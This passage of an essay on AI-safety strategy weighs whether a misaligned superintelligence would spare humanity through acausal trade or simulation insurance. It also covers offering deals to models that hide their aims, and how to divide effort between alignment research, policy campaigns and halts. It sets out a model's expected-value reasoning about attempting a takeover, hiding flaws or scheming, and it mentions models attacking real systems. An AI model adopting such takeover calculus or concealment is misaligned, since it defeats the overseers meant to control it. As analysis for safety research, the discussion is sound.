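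An AI might give up one star system more readily than half the universe, since Soares estimates that a star system is about 10^−24 of the resources within reach. But it would refuse to give up even one if it were sure enough that people had never been able to tell whether it would. It would need to be about as certain as someone who could predict 80 coin tosses in a row, and Soares thinks a superintelligence that had studied human brains could be that certain.

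Greenblatt accepts that decision theory won't get people a large share of the universe. But he complains that Soares spends most of the essay on whether people could get half of it, when the serious claim is that an AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people.

### Insurance from luckier worlds

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) is the most detailed reply to Soares. Matolcsi imagines a civilisation like ours that solves alignment, spreads across many galaxies, and uses a little of its wealth to run realistic simulations of worlds that are about to build superintelligence. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, leaves people in peace, and alters its own code so that it always will, the simulators give it ten real planets. The AI must alter its code before it is clever enough to find out whether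 its world is real.

An AI that took over our world couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. By sparing Earth, it would lose one planet if the world was real and gain ten if the world was simulated, so it should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of a simulation is above one in eleven. The ten planets would come from worlds where people succeeded, so the AI can gain more than it gives up, which was impossible in Soares's example.

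This is a form of acausal trade, in which two sides that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* makes the related argument that if the universe is large enough to contain distant agents who think as we do, respecting their values makes it more likely that they respect ours.

Soares had already objected to trades of this kind. He argued that people can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that a fifth of possible worlds like ours succeed, because the outcome may be almost settled already, even though nobody knows which way. If success from here would take 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the few worlds that got them could hardly secure one star for all the others. Matolcsi replies that the insurance could come from civilisations only roughly similar to ours, which may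 have had better prospects for centuries. If one such world in 20 succeeds, it has 19 failed worlds to insure, and insuring even a million would take a very small share of the galaxies it owns.

Soares also doubted that the survivors would want to pay. Matolcsi said he would, and that a small minority of rich survivors would be enough. But readers pointed out that nobody can bind their distant descendants, who will no longer be afraid of AI. One compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost a hundred-millionth of his wealth.

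Another reader argued that AIs could run simulations too. An AI that had won could simulate its own early situation many times, with no penalty for killing people, so that its younger self would expect to get away with it. If AIs win almost everywhere, they could run far more simulations than people could. People would then get less from bargaining the lower their chance of success, so this insurance would be least useful to the pessimists who most want it.

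The AI also has to care about such arguments. According to the Kimi study, training on the game with copies moved that language model towards causal decision theory, which gives no weight to a trade that rests only on predictions. Matolcsi wants people to actually run simulations partly because even an AI that follows causal decision theory might worry that it was inside one.

He accepts that the plan could fail in other ways. An AI might not take simulations seriously, or might kill billions of people while seizing power. Apart from promising to pay, people can do little about it today.

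### Offering AI systems a deal

People can bargain better with an AI before it is powerful enough to take over. A developer could offer to preserve a model, and later give it some resources, if it admits to having its own aims or exposes other misaligned models instead of waiting for a chance to seize power.

Suppose the model thinks it has a 10% chance of taking over, and values a takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. Trying is then worth 10. If the deal is worth 20 to it, it should accept only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep their word. A model with modest goals, such as to keep running, might value the deal at 90 and accept if it thought people were just over 11% likely to keep their word. But once a takeover is 95% likely to succeed, trying is worth 95, and even a guaranteed 90 isn't enough. Developers therefore have to make their offers early. Greenblatt expects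 impatient AIs to be more willing to accept.

People can't rely on what the AI promises in return. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. This is a strong objection to releasing an AI because it promises to be kind later, but a weaker one to paying an AI for something people can check straight away. If a model reveals a flaw it has hidden in a piece of software, for example, programmers can look for the flaw before they pay. A model's mere statement that it is well aligned isn't worth paying for, because they can't check it in the same way.

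The model also has reason to distrust the offer, because its developer controls what it sees and remembers and might have invented the offer as a test. Nor can the model sue if the company breaks the deal, goes bankrupt or obeys a government that forbids the payment. Developers could make their offers more believable by publishing them, giving the money to an independent trustee and keeping smaller promises first. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to store its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Keeping that promise for years would give later models some evidence that the company honours its commitments.

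A badly designed deal could also reward the wrong behaviour. If developers paid only models that confessed to hidden aims, an honest model would get nothing, and others might invent aims to confess. To guard against this, Matolcsi's proposal would give an AI that could have schemed but let people align it at least as much as one that seized power and handed it back.

### Does planning for failure make it more likely?

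One reader in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that relying on helpful aliens or other worlds amounted to giving up, because what people do now barely affects whether that help comes. Such hopes may also encourage recklessness. Yudkowsky wrote his essay about sunlight to answer people who want faster AI development and argue that superintelligence will be safe because the solar system has plenty of room.

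Suppose work on damage limitation raises F from 0 to 2, but distracts people enough to lower the chance of success by one percentage point. With S at 100, the expected value changes as follows:

| Original chance of success | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5.92 |
| 50% | 50 | 50.02 |
| 80% | 80 | 79.42 |

A pessimist can therefore accept some distraction that an optimist shouldn't. But if the work lowered the chance of success by two percentage points instead, even someone who started at 5% would be slightly worse off.

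Gloor hopes the people aiming for the best outcome succeed, and wants a few others to work on avoiding the worst. Greenblatt adds that his estimates shouldn't change what most people do. Whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, people would lose control of their future, and that is reason enough to prevent it. Matolcsi likewise warns against complacency.

Reassuring the public seems to be a more dangerous distraction than the research itself. A few people designing backup goals or testing deals take little away from the effort to solve alignment. But a company that told legislators its AI would probably spare everyone could weaken support for a halt without making the AI any more likely to spare them.

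## Dividing people and money among the strategies

All the strategies need the same people, so moving ten people to damage limitation leaves ten fewer for alignment research. In *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* (2022), Rafael Harth asked why people who were pessimistic about alignment still recommended working on it. He imagined someone who is over 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail, and who therefore advises everyone to keep working on it and ignore the others. Harth didn't claim that this described Yudkowsky, but he found it hard to see where the description was wrong.

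He listed three other approaches with a small chance of success: persuading many capabilities researchers to work on safety, searching for a simple description of human values, and getting countries to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one. He argued that if the chance of solving alignment is low enough, people should at least look at the alternatives.

### When to switch

No single figure can serve as that threshold, because the right choice depends on what the same people could achieve elsewhere. Suppose a hundred more researchers would raise the chance of solving alignment from 1% to 1.5%. They should campaign for a treaty instead only if that would raise the chance by more than half a percentage point. The 99% chance of failure doesn't affect this comparison.

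Readers told Harth that MIRI had probably looked at the alternatives and found them just as hopeless. He wanted to see the reasons and to have people judge every approach by the same standard. One suggestion was that supporters of policy work should first win a ban on gain-of-function research, as an easier test. Harth replied that one could equally tell alignment researchers to solve an easier problem first. He added that if the ban took eight years to win, the lesson might come too late to help with AI.

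A low estimate based on years of failure also differs from a low estimate of something few people have tried. Suppose each of 100 alignment researchers adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success. An untried alternative has a 5% chance of being ten times as productive and is otherwise useless, so on average it is half as good as alignment research, and moving everyone to it immediately would be a mistake. If five of the researchers stop to investigate it, they give up 0.05 points. But there is a 5% chance that the other 95 can then switch and add an extra 0.09 points each, an expected gain of about 0.43 points, which is more than eight times the loss.

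### MIRI's changes of strategy

MIRI has changed direction several times. It began in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, and turned to alignment within about three years. From 2013 it worked on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 it added engineering projects to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to align than today's trained networks.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the 2017 projects had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether they had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Many staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, but the work was going too slowly to meet the deadline, and trying to rescue it left less time to find something better. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the projects, and others looked for new ones. MIRI's yearly spending fell from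 $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

After MIRI lost hope in its own research, it waited to move to policy because it was no more hopeful about the alternatives than before. It changed course in 2023, after research had come to look less promising and policy more so. GPT-4 and its predecessor impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, which suggested that less time was left for research. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI still thought that policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

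Harth had asked for this comparison, though MIRI gave no figures for it. The surprise about the public also supports his case. MIRI had mostly talked to technical audiences before 2023, so it had little evidence for its low opinion of public campaigning.

MIRI then published a bestselling book and a draft agreement for a halt, and built up a governance team and a communications team of about seven people (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly about governance. It still supports a little technical alignment research. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025 fell short of its $6 million target, bringing in just over $1.8 million and a matching grant of $1.6 million.

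In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinema ads and for outdoor ads in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but complained that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so viewers would learn only that extinction is bad, which they already know. Nobody seems to have measured the campaign's effect yet.

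### Where the next person does most good

Economists have a standard rule for dividing a limited resource such as people. People should move from fields where the last person adds less to fields where the last person adds more, until the last person adds the same amount in each.

Suppose a thousand people can work on either alignment or policy. Each doubling of effort adds three percentage points to the chance of success in alignment and one in policy. The best division is then 750 people on alignment and 250 on policy, because the last person adds about 0.006 points in either field. If bad news reduces the value of a doubling in alignment from three points to a third of a point, 500 people should move to policy, but 250 should still work on alignment.

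A newcomer also has to consider how many people already work in each field. If 900 people work on alignment and 100 on policy, the next person adds three times as much in policy as in alignment, even with the original numbers that favour alignment. MIRI used similar reasoning to choose its style of campaigning. Many groups already sought compromises and built coalitions, so it decided to state its views bluntly. It left protests, and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, to groups that were better at them.

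A neglected field can later attract a lot of funding. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that committees backing candidates who favour AI safety had become a major source of election funding. The main committee on the other side, which had started with over $100 million, received no new donations in the previous quarter. Another dollar for election advertising probably achieves less than it would have two years earlier.

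Personal skills can outweigh all of this. Someone five times as good as the average alignment researcher, but only average at policy, should stay in alignment even in the crowded example. Harth accepted that MIRI might have had such an advantage, and wrote that in that case it could have said it would carry on with alignment while everyone else tried something else. A reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do outreach. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities for a similar reason. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that it should work on the technical side of safety standards and try to persuade government advisers and AI companies.

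The best use of a little money can also differ from the best use of a lot. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Soares what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the whole chip supply chain and stop selling chips. That plan isn't possible on $8 million a year.

### Strategies that help or hinder one another

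The examples so far have treated each strategy's benefits as separate, but a halt is worth much more if researchers know how to use it. Suppose humanity survives only if governments agree to a halt, which has a 10% chance, and researchers solve alignment during it, which has a 30% chance. The chance of survival is then 3%. Raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to the chance of survival, while raising the chance that researchers succeed by one point adds only 0.1. The halt is less likely than the research success, so it deserves more of the next effort. But if everyone left research to campaign for a halt, and the chance of solving alignment during one fell to zero, the campaign could not improve the chance of survival.

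Other strategies conflict with each other. One of Harth's readers pointed out that if alignment is easy and AI improves gradually, it makes sense to help careful developers stay ahead, whereas if alignment is very hard, it may make sense to build a global system to shut down AI research. The same organisation would struggle to do both. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to inspect its models can't easily campaign to close the company. MIRI accepts that it may get fewer invitations, at least for a while, because it is blunt.

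The conflict has shrunk for people who want a slowdown rather than a halt. Anthropic publicises its chief executive's call for companies to coordinate on a slower pace, so its staff can support that without opposing their employer. A funder can also avoid much of the problem by paying some organisations to work with companies and others to campaign against them.

Apparent progress in alignment research can also hurt a campaign. A reader of MIRI's 2024 update feared that MIRI would lose credibility if it kept saying alignment was hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, even if the progress was illusory. A defender of MIRI answered that the difficulty of alignment was a real reason for its policy, and that without it they would be much less keen on government intervention. If alignment turns out to be easier, people should trust MIRI less, and hiding the campaign's main premise to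 avoid this would be dishonest.

### What people in the field would choose

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked the leaders and researchers attending it where more effort should go and how likely humanity is to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of that likelihood was 25% and the mean was 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. These estimates cover every cause, so they don't measure the chance that alignment fails.

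Respondents rated each area from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). The risk that people will use AI to seize power scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. When respondents picked up to three kinds of work that most needed more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy, campaigns aimed at companies, and US–China relations. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, picked by 15%.

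The question was about the next dollar, and many respondents already worked on misaligned AI, so a low rating doesn't mean they thought it was a minor danger. Those who saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Forecasters now expect it sooner than they did in February, so the same people might answer differently today.

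One critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views and given them memos about human takeovers to read. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also thought that some respondents had assumed a fixed budget while others had asked for more of everything. With a sample of 59, that confusion could easily account for a score as close to zero as −0.14.

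Some technical researchers have stayed in research but switched to work that could help sooner. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read what a model writes may miss signs of trouble. After models attacked real computer systems, Anthropic also needed to find out why. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025), Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and chose its problems partly by what it could do better than others.

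This is MIRI's 2020 reasoning with a much shorter deadline. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, which is later than Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. The change makes sense for a team inside a company that may not slow down, but it would be a mistake for the whole field, because researchers would need slow projects ready if a long pause did come.

### The strategies under three beliefs

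The table uses invented numbers to compare the strategies under two opposite beliefs and an even split between them. The first belief is that alignment is hard but reachable, with a 40% chance of success. The second is that it is out of reach without decades of work, with a 1% chance. Extinction has a value of 0 and success a value of 100. Each figure in the table is the expected gain from the same extra effort, perhaps a hundred people for a few years.

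| Strategy | What the extra effort is supposed to do | Hard but reachable | Decades away | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment research | Adds directly to the chance of success | 1.00 (1st) | 0.02 (5th) | 0.51 (1st) |
| Safeguards and audits in companies | Makes a catastrophe slightly less likely | 0.80 (2nd) | 0.05 (4th) | 0.43 (2nd) |
| Campaign for a two-year pause | Makes a pause 2 points likelier; the pause adds 20 points to the chance of success on the first belief and 1 on the second | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.02 (5th) | 0.21 (4th) |
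| Campaign for a long halt | Makes a halt 1 point likelier; the halt adds 30 points on the first belief and 50 on the second | 0.30 (4th) | 0.50 (1st) | 0.40 (3rd) |
| Damage limitation | Raises the value of failure by 0.2 | 0.12 (5th) | 0.20 (2nd) | 0.16 (5th) |
| New theory and human enhancement | Helps mainly if a halt provides the time | 0.05 (6th) | 0.10 (3rd) | 0.08 (6th) |
| Planning a forcible pivotal act | Makes rivals hurry, which costs less when there is little chance to lose | −0.50 (7th) | −0.05 (7th) | −0.28 (7th) |

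The first ranking depends on more researchers still making a real difference. If alignment is reachable but the field is so crowded that they would add only 0.2, research falls from first place to fourth. The second ranking depends on campaigners being able to make a halt at least one point more likely. If they can manage only a fifth of a point, their campaign is worth 0.10, half as much as damage limitation. Pivotal acts come last on the assumption that planning one frightens rivals, as Critch argues. Someone who thinks a group could plan one in secret, with a limited AI it could trust, would rank them higher.

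The third ranking depends on the even split. On these numbers, a person's next effort should go to alignment research until they are more than 59% confident that alignment is decades away, and to campaigning for a halt after that. At that point their overall chance of success is about 17%, so they can have good reason to switch long before it falls to Harth's 1%. If campaigners can add only a fifth of a percentage point to the chance of a halt, the switch comes at 83% confidence, when the chance of success is below 8%. The effort should then go to damage limitation rather than a halt.

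People who are too uncertain to choose any probability could put about 60% of the effort into alignment research and 40% into a halt. Whichever belief is true, they would then do at most about 0.3 worse than the best choice, compared with up to 0.48 worse if they put everything into research and 0.7 worse if they put everything into a halt.

### How far to trust an unpopular estimate

Soares said in an interview that there is more than a 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. At the summit, where most attendees worked on AI risk professionally, the median estimate for the rest of the century was less than half that. Someone who agrees with Soares has to decide whether to act on his estimate or move towards the others.

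Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident that alignment is decades away, and their colleagues are 30% confident on average. Giving both opinions equal weight yields 60%, just above the 59% at which a halt becomes the better option in the table. Switching from alignment research to working for a halt is therefore better only if the pessimist gives their own opinion about half the weight or more. In the version where a halt is harder to get, they would need to give it almost 90% of the weight.

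How much weight a pessimist should give to colleagues' optimism depends on why they disagree. A pessimist who has found a flaw in a popular alignment method should explain it to colleagues before deferring to them, since they may not have seen it. Agreement among colleagues is also weaker evidence if they all learned the subject from the same people, or if their salaries depend on optimism. The same applies to agreement among pessimists who all learned the subject from Yudkowsky.

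Past predictions are better evidence, and Yudkowsky's record is mixed. A critic of MIRI's communications strategy points out that he once expected a small group to write a self-improving program, and that he dismissed neural networks and underrated computing power. Soares defends his confidence by comparing humanity to a chess player who can be sure of losing to Magnus Carlsen without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate. Leonardo da Vinci likewise guessed that people would fly, because birds do, without knowing what an aeroplane would look like. But climate scientists who predict the temperature in 2100 can also say something about 2040 and 2070, and a chess expert would expect Carlsen's position to improve well before the end. Pessimists who want others to adopt their estimates should be able to name some signs that would appear along the way.

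They should also doubt their estimates of the alternatives. MIRI was wrong about how the public would react, and Soares admits to a more recent mistake. A day or two before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead. Coxon resigned anyway, his warning spread around the world, and Soares says he is "super glad that he ignored my advice".

People need to defer less to others' views when choosing their own work than when making decisions that commit other people. If everyone adopted the average view, perhaps nobody would explore the possibility that it is wrong, and a researcher who leaves a crowded field for a neglected one risks little besides their own time. A funder who controls half the money in the field should give colleagues' views more weight, because closing every alignment team based on one person's pessimism would be hard to undo.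 Someone planning to disable other people's computers should give others' views even more weight, because of the unilateralist's curse.
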